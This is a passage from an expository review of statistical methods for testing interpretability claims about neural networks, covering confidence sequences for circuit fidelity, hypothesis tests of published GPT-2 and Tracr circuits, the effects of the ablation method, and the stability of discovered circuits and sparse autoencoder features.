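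The correction for testing several concepts is a stricter relative of e-BH. The first concept needs an e-value of at least m/α, the second m/(2α), and so on. Six features with e-values of 300 among 89 candidates would all pass e-BH at α = 0.05, but none would pass this rule, because the first would need 1,780.

### Confidence intervals that allow repeated checking

A test only establishes that an effect probably exists, but often the researcher also wants to know its size. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies the same reasoning to estimates. The method requires three choices before the experiment:

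- the population of inputs, such as IOI prompts from a given template
- the population of interventions, such as replacing a random tenth of the units
- a score between 0 and 1 for each run.

The estimand is the average score over these inputs and interventions. The simplest 95% confidence interval for it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the number of runs n and the range of the scores. The interval extends on each side of the observed average by

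√(log(2/0.05) / 2n),

or about 0.043 for 1,000 runs. The researcher has to fix n in advance.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after every run, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Asiaee builds one by dividing the 5% allowance for error among the sample sizes. The interval after n runs gets a share of 0.05 × 6/(π²n²), and these shares add up to 0.05 because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. After 1,000 runs, the share is about 0.00000003. Replacing 0.05 with this share in the formula gives a half-width of 0.095. The researcher would need about 5,800 runs to bring the half-width back to 0.043.

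These intervals are very wide for small samples. If ablation lowers the score on 16 of 20 prompts, the estimated share is 80%. The fixed-sample Hoeffding interval runs from just under 50% to 100%, and the version that allows monitoring runs from about 30% to 100%.

Betting produces narrower confidence sequences. For each candidate value m of the true average, an imaginary gambler bets that m is wrong, and each score Y multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(Y − m). The number λ sets the size and direction of the bet and depends only on earlier scores. The confidence sequence contains every m for which the gambler's wealth is still below 20. The half-wealth bets on the invented data use m = 0.5 and λ = 1. They bring the gambler's wealth to 41, so the confidence sequence excludes 50%.

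Hoeffding's interval has the same width however much the scores vary. A gambler wins quickly when nearly all the scores are close to 1 and m is 0.9, so betting saves the most runs when the scores vary little.

Asiaee tested the coverage in 500 simulated experiments, checking the interval after every ten runs and stopping as soon as it excluded a value chosen in advance. At the 95% level, the betting intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time. The Hoeffding intervals contained it every time, so they are wider than necessary.

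### Compressed networks and the choice of intervention

The first application was to a small network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Asiaee simplified its second hidden layer, reducing 512 units to as few as 32, and tested whether the simplified network still behaved like the original under intervention. In each run, Asiaee took two pictures and replaced the activations of some randomly chosen units on the first picture with their values on the second, then made the corresponding change in the simplified network and checked whether the two networks predicted the same digit.

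When each unit had a 10% chance of being replaced, several simplified networks agreed with the original on more than 90% of runs. The table shows how many runs were needed to establish agreement of more than 90%, or of at least 95%, for two ways of reducing the layer to 256 units.

| Method | Observed agreement | Claim | Runs with Hoeffding | Runs with betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging units | 98.4% | At least 90% | 1,219 | 93 |
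| Merging units | 98.4% | At least 95% | 9,849 | 342 |
| Removing the units that vary least | 99.0% | At least 90% | 1,141 | 64 |
| Removing the units that vary least | 99.0% | At least 95% | 6,888 | 252 |

The savings here are between 13-fold and 29-fold, and Asiaee gives a range of 10 to 30 overall. They are this large partly because the Hoeffding sequence is an inefficient baseline. With a sample size fixed in advance, 29 runs without a disagreement would rule out agreement of 90% or less at the 5% level, since 0.9²⁹ = 0.047. Betting needs 64 runs even for a perfect copy of the network, largely because Asiaee caps λ at 0.5. Each agreement then multiplies the wealth by at most 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 1.05, so the wealth needs at least 62 runs to reach 20.

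The choice of intervention mattered more than the type of interval. When each unit had a 50% chance of replacement, agreement for the second method fell from 99% to 69%, and no simplified network came near 90%. Because both figures describe the same pair of networks, a report that the simplified network is "99% faithful" is incomplete without the replacement rate. At the higher rate, the measure of agreement also began to matter. In one comparison, the networks agreed on 67% of predicted digits but scored 58% on a measure based on the full set of predicted probabilities, and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

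Researchers can also search for failures without changing the estimand by choosing suspicious interventions more often and giving each of those results less weight. If an intervention makes up 1% of the declared population but 5% of the runs, each of its results gets one-fifth of the usual weight. In Asiaee's tests this brought little benefit. To establish that agreement was below 70%, ordinary random sampling needed a median of 88 runs, compared with 118 for a sampler that learned from earlier failures. To establish agreement of at least 90% in a borderline case, random sampling needed 1,217 runs and the learning sampler needed 3,800.

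A confidence interval cannot show whether a method was implemented correctly. A method called hard pruning kept 384 of the 512 units, and the resulting network agreed with the original only 10.1% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. Removing the same number of units at random left 98.8% agreement. Hard pruning did so much worse than random removal that its implementation may be faulty, but the interval around 10.1% would be just as narrow whether or not it was.

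### Certifying circuits in GPT-2

Asiaee also applied the method to proposed IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, containing between 3 and 13 attention heads. Each run used a clean prompt and a corrupted version of it. Asiaee ran the model on the corrupted prompt, restored the circuit's activations from the clean one and measured how much of the original behaviour came back:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

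Each term is the difference between the model's logits for the right name and the wrong one. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the model's preference for the right name. Asiaee counts scores below 0 as 0 and scores above 1 as 1.

Average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972 for all the circuits. After 2,000 runs, the half-width was about 0.070 with Hoeffding and 0.005 with betting. For the 13-head circuit, betting established recovery of at least 0.90 after 102 runs and at least 0.95 after 357, while Hoeffding needed 1,875 runs to establish 0.90. The 3-head circuit passed the same two thresholds after 110 and 840 runs with betting. These run counts apply to one circuit chosen in advance. Someone who tests five circuits and reports the best could apply a Bonferroni correction, which raises the wealth the gambler must reach from 20 to 100. Asiaee recommends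 replacing this correction with methods based on e-values, such as e-BH.

The full circuit recovered 0.972 and the 3-head version 0.964, but their separate intervals overlap slightly. Running both circuits on the same prompts and building a confidence sequence for the difference would be a better comparison. Asiaee did this for two of the simplified digit networks, whose agreement with the original differed by 0.033. The betting interval of ±0.016 excluded zero, while the Hoeffding interval of ±0.067 did not.

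Clipping scores at 0 and 1 can make a circuit look better than it is. If a patch fully restores the behaviour on half of the prompts and makes it worse by the same amount on the other half, the average recovery is 0, but the average clipped score is 0.5. More runs would only narrow the interval around 0.5. Asiaee acknowledges that the method's guarantee covers the estimate of a chosen score, not whether that score captures the mechanism.

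## Six published circuits put to statistical tests

A high recovery score, such as the 0.97 that Asiaee measured for a circuit in GPT-2, leaves two possibilities open. The rest of the network might do the task without the circuit, and the circuit might contain parts it doesn't need. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised tests for both and applied them to six circuits. (This is not the Shi whose team sorted claims about features into six levels.)

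Two of the circuits are correct by construction. Tracr is a compiler that turns a simple program into the weights of a tiny transformer, the type of network used in language models, so researchers know which connections the program uses. One of these networks reverses a sequence, and the other computes what proportion of the tokens are the letter x. Researchers discovered the other four circuits in trained models:

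- Induction: continue a repeated pattern, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley" (a two-layer model).
- Indirect object identification, or IOI: name the person who receives something (GPT-2 small).
- Greater-than: complete a range of years with a later year (GPT-2 small).
- Docstring: give the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function (a four-layer model).

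### Running a circuit on its own

The team treats a model as a graph. The nodes are mainly attention heads and MLPs, the layers that process each token separately, and an edge means that one component takes another's output as input. A circuit is a set of edges that connects the model's input to its output, and the remaining edges are its complement.

In the greater-than task, a prompt might be "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19". The model should continue with a two-digit number above 73. Its score is the probability it gives to numbers that fit, minus the probability it gives to numbers that don't.

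To run only the circuit, the team also needed a corrupted prompt, with 1901 in place of 1973. It gave every edge outside the circuit the value that edge had on the corrupted prompt, so information about the 73 can reach the output only through the circuit. It did the same for the other discovered circuits except induction, where it set the missing inputs to zero.

Faithfulness is the average squared difference between the circuit's score and the full model's, so lower values are better. If the model scores 0.8 on a prompt and the circuit scores 0.6, the squared difference for that prompt is 0.04.

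### Three strict tests

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the full model. If Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the null hypothesis is

|P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < ε.

The team set ε to 0.1, so the circuit should win on between 40% and 60% of all prompts. The test statistic is the distance between the observed share of wins and 50%. The p-value is the probability of a distance at least that large if the true share is 60%, the upper end of the permitted range.

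Like any sign test, this one ignores the size of the differences. It rejects a circuit that scores 0.001 below the model on every prompt, but passes one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest. Applied literally, the formula would also reject a perfect copy, because a perfect copy never scores higher than the model. The two Tracr circuits are perfect copies, and the team counted them as equivalent without running the test.

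The independence test checks whether the complement's scores are unrelated to the full model's, as they should be if the circuit alone performs the task. The team measured the association with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which also detects nonlinear relationships. They then shuffled the full model's scores across prompts many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that gave a stronger association than the real pairing.

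Testing for independence is an imperfect way to check that the complement can't do the task. A complement that scores the same on every prompt would pass, even if that score were perfect. A complement that can't do the task might fail if its scores dip slightly on prompts where the full model also scores lower.

For minimality, the team removes one edge from the circuit and measures the average absolute change in score. To judge whether the change is large, it compares the edge with edges that are presumably useless:

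1. Add a random path from input to output to the circuit, with at least one new edge.
2. Remove one of the new edges and record how much the score changes.
3. Repeat 1,000 times, or 10,000 times for the two GPT-2 circuits.

The null hypothesis is that the original edge matters more than 90% of such random edges. If it is rejected, the edge counts as unnecessary, and one unnecessary edge is enough for the circuit to fail. Because the team tests every edge, it applies a Bonferroni correction, which here makes it easier for a circuit to pass. When a single edge is tested against 1,000 random ones, it counts as unnecessary if it outranks fewer than about 88% of them. For a circuit with 100 edges, the cut-off drops to about 87%.

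### Passing by not being rejected

In all three strict tests, the null hypothesis describes the ideal circuit, so a circuit passes when the data fail to reject it. The caption of the paper's main table must have this reversed, since it seems to define a tick as a rejection of the null hypothesis. Under the appendix's criterion, a circuit passes the independence test when the null hypothesis is kept. The table's results for that test fit this criterion, with a tick for the induction circuit (p = 0.669) and a cross for IOI (p = 0.01).

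Under this design, a circuit is more likely to pass when the sample is small. In the invented data set, switching a feature off lowered the model's score on 16 of 20 prompts. The model without that feature is a kind of circuit, and it beats the full model on 4 of the 20 prompts. The equivalence test gives p = 0.051, so this circuit passes, although an ordinary sign test on the same data gives p = 0.012 and would lead the researcher to report that the feature matters. With 40 prompts and the same proportions, the equivalence test gives p = 0.006 and the circuit fails, whereas with six prompts or fewer no circuit can fail.

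A pass is therefore weak evidence unless the researcher also reports the test's power to detect a bad circuit. Suppose a circuit does worse than the model on 75% of prompts. It would still pass about 77% of the time with 20 prompts, but less than 1% of the time with 200. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often bad circuits pass the equivalence and independence tests. This makes the induction circuit's pass on independence hard to interpret, especially as the data for that task contain only 40 text sequences.

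Medical statisticians reverse the burden of proof when they want to show that a cheap drug works as well as an established one. Their null hypothesis is that the two drugs differ by a meaningful amount, and they have to reject it. Lakens (2017) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests, in *Equivalence Tests*. One test has to reject every effect at or below a lower bound, and the other has to reject every effect at or above an upper bound.

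For a circuit, the researcher would have to reject both a win rate of 40% or less and a win rate of 60% or more. This is impossible with 20 prompts, because even a 10 to 10 split gives p = 0.24, so a small sample now counts against the circuit. About 215 prompts would give an 80% chance of establishing equivalence if the true win rate is 50%, according to Lakens's approximate formula, adapted to this case.

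The bounds need a justification. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest asking, for instance, what smallest difference would still support one's theory. The sign test rejects the circuit that scores 0.001 below the model on every prompt, but a test on the average difference in score, with bounds of ±0.05 for example, would accept it.

### Two comparisons with random circuits

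The other two tests, which the team calls flexible, work the usual way. The circuit passes if the data reject the null hypothesis, so small samples make it harder to pass.

The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit is more faithful than random circuits. The team builds each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reaches a chosen number of edges. The null hypothesis is that the proposed circuit beats fewer than 90% of random circuits. With 100 random circuits, it has to beat at least 96 to pass, because a circuit that beats 90% of random circuits overall would beat 95 or more out of 100 in 5.8% of samples.

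The partial necessity test compares the damage from removing the proposed circuit with the damage from removing random circuits of the same size. The random circuits come either from the edges outside the proposed circuit or from the whole model, where they can share edges with the proposed circuit.

The table gives the results. Shi and colleagues report the flexible tests for the four discovered circuits. The last two columns show whether removing the circuit did significantly more damage than removing random circuits.

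| Circuit | Equivalence (share of wins) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality | Beats random circuits with this share of the model's edges | More damage than random circuits from the complement | More damage than random circuits from the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversal | Pass, by construction | Pass (1.000) | Pass | – | – | – |
| Tracr, proportion | Pass, by construction | Pass (1.000) | Pass | – | – | – |
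| Induction | Fail (0.03) | Pass (0.669) | Pass | 30% | Yes | Yes |
| IOI | Fail (0.24) | Fail (0.01) | Fail | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Greater-than | Fail (0.07) | Fail (0.000) | Fail | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Docstring | Fail (0.10) | Fail (0.01) | Conflicting | 30% | Yes | No |

The p-value of 0.000 for greater-than means no shuffle, or almost none, gave a stronger association than the real pairing. The formula lacks the extra 1 that keeps a p-value based on random comparisons above zero.

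The paper is inconsistent about whether the docstring circuit is minimal. The circuit passes in the main text and table, but the appendix says that only the induction and Tracr circuits pass, and that fewer than half of the docstring edges stand out from the random ones. The main text also says that a few docstring edges can be removed without affecting faithfulness, because the random edges used for comparison have almost no effect. An edge can therefore have a larger effect than nearly all of them and still contribute very little.

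None of the four discovered circuits performs like the full model, and for three of them the complement retains some information about the task. The team also removed edges from the two GPT-2 circuits, starting with those that mattered least. The greater-than circuit could lose about half of its edges and the IOI circuit about a fifth, with little change in faithfulness.

### What beating random circuits establishes

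The difficulty of the sufficiency test depends largely on the size of the random circuits. A random circuit that contains the whole proposed circuit should do about as well, and larger random circuits are more likely to contain it. Suppose each edge of the model has an independent 90% chance of being in the random circuit. A proposed circuit with 5 edges is then included 59% of the time, one with 20 edges 12% of the time, and one with 100 edges almost never. So a circuit with many edges can more easily beat very large random circuits. The 90% for IOI and greater-than, against 30% for the two small circuits, therefore doesn't mean the IOI and greater-than circuits are better explanations.

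Shi and colleagues partly correct for this. If a circuit is solely responsible for the model's performance on a task, random circuits should match its faithfulness only about as often as they contain it. The induction and docstring circuits have similar results in the basic comparison, but random circuits contain one more often than the other. Shi and colleagues conclude that the induction circuit is closer to the ideal.

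A circuit that beats 90% of random circuits can still be unfaithful, because the test only ranks it against them. The greater-than circuit scored below the full model on about 93% of inputs and still beat random circuits that had 90% of the model's edges. Many better circuits could also exist. There are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 edges out of 1,000, and even if only a minute fraction of these form connected circuits, a tenth of that fraction could still be an enormous number. Random circuits are also a weak baseline for a circuit found by searching for high faithfulness. A fairer baseline would be the result of an equally thorough search for something else, such as a circuit fitted to scrambled answers.

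As with the randomised networks used to test probes, what a comparison with random circuits shows depends on how they are chosen. Random circuits drawn from the complement exclude every edge of the proposed circuit, so removing any of the four discovered circuits easily did more damage than removing them. When the random circuits came from the whole model, removing the docstring circuit no longer did significantly more damage. The lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that removing the docstring circuit does less damage, although the paper's caption gives that as the meaning of a cross in this comparison.

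The removal tests also showed, oddly, that removing the whole model did less damage than removing just the circuit for IOI and greater-than. This is possible because "removing" here means substituting values from a corrupted prompt. Suppose the full model scores the right name 3 points above the wrong one, and scores the two equally on the corrupted prompt. Removing everything then gives a squared difference of 3² = 9. Removing only the circuit can give a larger difference if the remaining components favour the wrong name. GPT-2 has attention heads that lower the right name's score in the IOI task, which may explain the result there. The effect disappeared when the team substituted zeros, and the team concludes that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

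### How the ablation method changes the score

The choice of substitute values matters for every test of this kind. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that no two of seven earlier studies used the same ablation method. They then retested three published circuits in several ways.

For IOI, the score was the share of the full model's preference for the right name that the circuit recovers. The circuit's discoverers had reported 87%. They ablated every node outside the circuit, replaced its activation with an average over other prompts, and kept each node in the circuit only at the tokens where it was supposed to act. Changing one choice at a time moved the score:

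| Change to the method | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Substitute values from a corrupted prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ignore token positions | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the average | Higher |
| Average the percentages for each prompt, instead of averaging first and then taking a percentage | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version closest to the discoverers' hypothesis, with specific edges at specific tokens, had a median well above 100%, so the circuit gives the right name a larger advantage than the full model does.

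An example with two prompts shows the arithmetic behind the last row of the table. Suppose the full model's preference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on the other, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 0.3. Dividing the circuit's average preference by the model's gives 1.65/2.05, or 80%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 300%, gives 188%. In the real data, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model much better on average than on individual prompts.

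Miller and colleagues ablated the whole model on a task about which sport an athlete plays. When they substituted averages, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing among three sports. When they substituted values from a prompt about another athlete, who always played a different sport, accuracy was 0% because the model named that athlete's sport. The second method adds wrong information as well as removing the original.

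Even in a compiled model, which edges belong to the circuit depends on how they are tested. In the Tracr network that computes proportions, one edge carries only the positions of the tokens. These are the same on every prompt, so substituting values from another prompt changes nothing and the edge counts as unnecessary. Setting the edge to zero destroys the positions, so the edge counts as essential. Earlier researchers scored three circuit-finding algorithms against the circuit found by setting edges to zero, although the algorithms worked by substituting values from other prompts. All three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the circuit found by substitution, all three were perfect.

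They conclude that the ablation method is part of the definition of the task. For the IOI circuit, researchers should replace activations with zeros if they want the circuit to include the components that make GPT-2 predict a name at all, and with averages if they only want to explain how it selects between names.

Some of the induction circuit's lead may come from a closer match between the method used to find it and the method used to test it. The team tested it by replacing activations with zeros, as its discoverers had done. For the IOI circuit, the team used activations from corrupted prompts, which tend to give that circuit lower scores than the averages its discoverers used. The docstring circuit, tested edge by edge, also scores much higher with averages than with corrupted prompts.

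### Later tests of circuits

Comparison with random edges has since become fairly common. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes extra training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer edges. Cutting the resulting induction circuit reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, while cutting the same number of random edges left it at 0.96. The contrast was smaller on an agreement task, where cutting the circuit reduced accuracy from 0.74 to 0.22 and cutting random edges reduced it to 0.62.

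*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tests circuits that track whether a noun refers to something alive. It compares them with random edge sets of the same size, both by keeping the edges and by removing them. In four models, each discovered circuit led the random sets by 86 to 94 percentage points at the size where it first reached 85% faithfulness. In a more demanding test of whether the circuit is the only one, the researchers removed 32 edges belonging to a GPT-2 circuit with 86% faithfulness and searched the remaining edges for a replacement. The best they found reached about 2% faithfulness.

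The random baseline isn't always near zero. On two sets of multiple-choice questions in *Query Circuits* (2025), random circuits had faithfulness scores of about 0.1 to 0.2, and so did the complements of the discovered circuits. A discovered circuit that scored 0.2 on those questions would be no better than a random one.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four meanings of minimality, with guarantees for each. In the weakest, the circuit has at least one component whose removal breaks it. In a stronger version, removing any single component breaks it, which is close to what Shi and colleagues test. But a circuit can satisfy that and still be too large. Suppose three components add 1, 1 and −1 to a score that has to stay at 1. Removing any one of them changes the total to 0 or 2, but removing the second and third together leaves it at 1.

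Ruling this out requires testing combinations of edges, which is feasible only for small circuits. *Circuit Condensation* tests 5,952 combinations across 19 circuits. Testing edges one at a time can also make a circuit look useless. In the paper's largest docstring circuit, removing any single edge lowered accuracy by less than 0.05.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. Many researchers keep all the outgoing edges of each component in a circuit, instead of only the edges they selected. Doing this raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. For IOI, testing edges gave the higher score, so neither level of detail is always more lenient.

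In the same study, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits do better on words as common as those used to find the circuits, and found no reliable advantage. Unlike the strict tests, this test came with a power calculation. It had 80% power only for advantages of at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller ones.

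## Finding the same circuit again with new data or settings

The tests on the six published circuits did not check whether repeating the search with new prompts would find the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the circuit found by a search as an estimate from a sample of prompts. Another sample will give a somewhat different circuit, and they argue that researchers should report how much it differs.

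### From prompts to a circuit

The search begins with the effect of one edge on one prompt. Let Y be the model's score on the task, such as its preference for the right name in the IOI task. The researcher runs the model on a prompt x, then runs it again with the value on edge e replaced by the value from a corrupted prompt. The edge's effect is

S(e, x) = Y(x, with e corrupted) − Y(x).

If the preference falls from 3.0 to 2.4, the effect is −0.6. The estimand is the average effect over all prompts of this kind, which the researcher estimates with the average over the prompts she has.

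Measuring the exact effects of all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts would take about 65 million runs, at two runs per edge and prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates each effect by multiplying the change in the edge's value by the gradient of the score, which covers all the edges in two forward passes and one backward pass. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the clean and the corrupted input.

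In the last step, selection, the researcher keeps the edges with the largest average effects, up to some limit, and drops any that no longer connect to the rest. A small difference in average effect can therefore determine whether an edge is kept or dropped. Suppose that two edges are candidates for the last place and that their true average effects are 1.00 and 0.95. Suppose also that the two effects vary independently between prompts, each with a standard deviation equal to its average. With 100 prompts, the weaker edge is selected about 36% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, it is selected in about one in 7,000 searches.

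### How much the circuits change

Méloux and colleagues first measured how much an edge's effect varies between prompts, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the size of the average). It was often about 0.5 for exact effects in GPT-2 small and often above 1 for EAP. EAP's scores had a smaller standard deviation than the exact effects, but their averages were smaller by a larger factor.

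This variation does not by itself make the averages unreliable. An edge may truly matter more on some prompts than on others, and even with a coefficient of variation of 1, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 10% of the mean. But for edges near the cut-off, an error that small can change whether the edge is included in the circuit.

The team compared whole circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two circuits of 200 edges that share 120 have 280 distinct edges between them, so they score 120/280 = 0.43. Two random sets of 200 edges from GPT-2 small would share about one edge and score about 0.003.

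The team used a bootstrap to imitate new samples. For each combination of model and task, it drew 100 sets of prompts at random from the original data, with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times in a set and others not at all. It reran the whole search on each set. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement (choosing a singular or plural verb). The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits and, in brackets, the share of inputs on which a circuit's prediction differed from the full model's.

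| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.67 (11%) | 0.39 (66%) | 0.34 (69%) |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 (8%) | 0.66 (80%) | 0.69 (75%) |
| Greater-than | – | 0.42 (21%) | 0.33 (21%) |

The overall average was 0.56, which means that circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average exceeds 0.8, or about 89% shared edges, over at least 100 resamples. Only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement passed, and its perfect score is a little suspicious because the team reports no difference between the circuit's and the model's output probabilities, yet the circuit and the model make different predictions on 8% of inputs.

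The Llama results are weaker evidence of instability than they look. Most of these circuits disagree with the model on two-thirds or more of the inputs, and a search that fails to find a good circuit may easily return a different poor one each time. Some of the circuits are also tiny. In a related experiment, the IOI circuits for the Instruct model had between 3 and 12 edges. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges score 5/7 = 0.71, which is below the suggested minimum. The IOI result for GPT-2 small is more worrying, because those circuits are reasonably faithful and still change a good deal.

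Circuits were more stable when the team generated new data sets (0.79) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80) than when it bootstrapped the data. The team concludes that the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. But a bootstrap is supposed to imitate fresh samples of the same size, so bootstrapped and new data sets should produce about the same variation. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuits' error was also much higher in the bootstrap (66%) than with new data (15%), so the data sets probably differed in size or content.

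Changing the search settings also changes which circuit is found. For the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, the team varied the data, the approximation and the pruning together and collected 330 circuits. These used 464 different edges, and about half of those edges appeared in at least 10% of the circuits. Only four appeared in more than 80%, according to the team's list of frequencies. A caption gives this number as seven, but seven is the number above 70%.

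Circuits that vary in this way can still be more alike than random ones. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analyst's choices for one task in GPT-2 small and measured an instability of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. The Jaccard index also gives trivial and vital edges equal weight. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), circuits from two samples had Jaccard indices of 0.58 to 0.77, but the steering directions computed from them were nearly parallel (cosine similarity 0.90 to 0.97) and changed the model's behaviour by similar amounts. Those directions average over many features, so replacing a few edges hardly affects them.

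### Better approximations and different templates

Some of the instability comes from the gradient approximation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, replace EAP-IG with CEAP. Suppose the input moves from corrupted to clean. In the first half of the path, an activation rises from 0 to 1 and the gradient is 2. In the second half, the activation stays at 1 and the gradient is 0. The activation's real contribution is 2 × 1 = 2. EAP-IG multiplies the total change, 1, by the average gradient, also 1, and gets 1. CEAP multiplies each small change by the gradient at that point, adds the products, and gets 2.

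The team drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task, in four models, and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another about as much as EAP-IG's did, or more, and the two methods' circuits were about equally faithful.

Other variation reflects real differences between prompts. Wu and colleagues also found a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups according to the prompt's template, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them. If an edge has an effect of 1 in one template and 0 in the other, averaging over more prompts from an equal mix of the two only gives a more precise estimate of 0.5, which describes neither template. Méloux and colleagues report high stability under paraphrasing, but they did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, and they compared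 circuits averaged over whole data sets, so their result does not necessarily conflict with this one.

### Edges that survive many settings

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, tries to separate robust edges from those that depend on the analyst's choice of threshold. The method starts with an attribution graph, a map of how learned features affect one another on a single prompt. Analysts normally prune this graph once, keeping the nodes and edges that account for a chosen share of the total influence. Parekh prunes the same graph under B different settings and gives each edge a stability score,

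s(e) = (number of settings that keep e) / B.

Edges with a score of 1 form the core. Parekh calls edges with scores of at least 0.5 but below 1 contingent, and the rest noise. The settings combine a strict limit on nodes with a lenient one on edges, and the reverse. If each setting only removed edges from the previous circuit, the core would be the same as the strictest circuit.

Parekh tested the method on short factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The core was about 40 times smaller than the set of all edges that survived any setting. For a causal check on 20 prompts, Parekh patched the core's nodes with their activations from a prompt with a different answer, and measured how far the output moved toward that answer:

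| Nodes patched | Average movement |
|---|---|
| Core | 19.4 |
| Random nodes, same number | 6.8 |
| Nodes with similar influence, same number | 1.6 |
| All nodes that survived any setting | 34.2 |

The paper's p-value of 0.0004 appears to refer to the comparison with nodes of similar influence. Oddly, these nodes did worse than random ones, which makes them the easier comparison. Even so, the core moved the output nearly three times as far as random nodes did. The evidence for individual edges is weaker. In an analysis with three settings, the rank correlation between an edge's stability and the effect of ablating it was only 0.29.

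An edge's score depends on which settings the analyst includes, so a score of 0.9 does not mean the edge has a 90% probability of being real. An edge that survives three of nine settings scores 0.33 and counts as noise. If the analyst adds six lenient settings that all keep it, it scores 9/15 = 0.6 and counts as contingent, though she has learned nothing new about the model. All the settings also prune the same graph, so if the graph exaggerates an edge's weight, the error recurs in every setting. Parekh says the score is not a posterior probability and does not control the false discovery rate. Stability selection, the method the score is modeled on, resamples the data and does control errors under certain assumptions.

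Recurrence across bootstrap samples is not such a probability either. In the invented data set, ablating a feature lowered the score on 16 of 20 prompts. Suppose a search keeps the feature whenever a sign test is significant, which requires lower scores on at least 15 prompts. If the researcher resamples the 20 prompts, the search will keep the feature in about 80% of the resamples. The rate would be the same if the feature did nothing and the 16 lower scores were due to chance, because every resample draws on the same 20 prompts.

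### Training the autoencoder twice

Many circuits have an autoencoder's latents as their nodes, and these can change too. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting weights may learn different latents. Earlier researchers found overlaps as low as 30%. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that much better agreement is possible.

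Their measure pairs latents one-to-one across two autoencoders so that the average absolute cosine similarity is as high as possible. For TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents, trained on Pythia-160M, the average was about 0.80, compared with roughly 0.15 for unrelated directions. The 0.80 is somewhat inflated because the team chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. The measure also ignores the sign of the similarity, and in Bal's toy network this matched latents to features on which they never fired.

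The average combines common and rare latents, whose similarity scores differ widely. Latents that fired on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, compared with 0.96 for those that fired on more than 26,700 per million. Latents in larger autoencoders may also be less likely to have a match in another training run. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 92% of latents had a match in a second run when the autoencoder had 512 latents, but only 55% did when it had 32,768.

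A latent that fails to recur may still be meaningful. In one of Song and colleagues' experiments with artificial data, the autoencoder had twice as many latents as true features. The true features had close matches among the latents (0.95), but the two runs agreed less with each other (0.77), because several latents could match the same feature and each run learned different ones.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable latents contribute most of the reconstruction and prediction performance, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface forms of words. Yet the unstable latents often span the same small subspace in every run. For example, if a model represents compass bearings as points on a circle, one autoencoder might learn latents for north, east, south and west, and another for the four directions in between. The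 closest match for any latent would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71, although both sets span the same plane.

Stability also does not show that a latent is useful to the model. Two autoencoders could find identical directions in an untrained network. Song and colleagues say that consistency cannot replace tests of faithfulness.

### Several circuits that fit perfectly

More prompts reduce noise, but not non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* contains a compact example. A network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. XOR (written ⊕) gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. The network combines six components with XOR:

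- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0.

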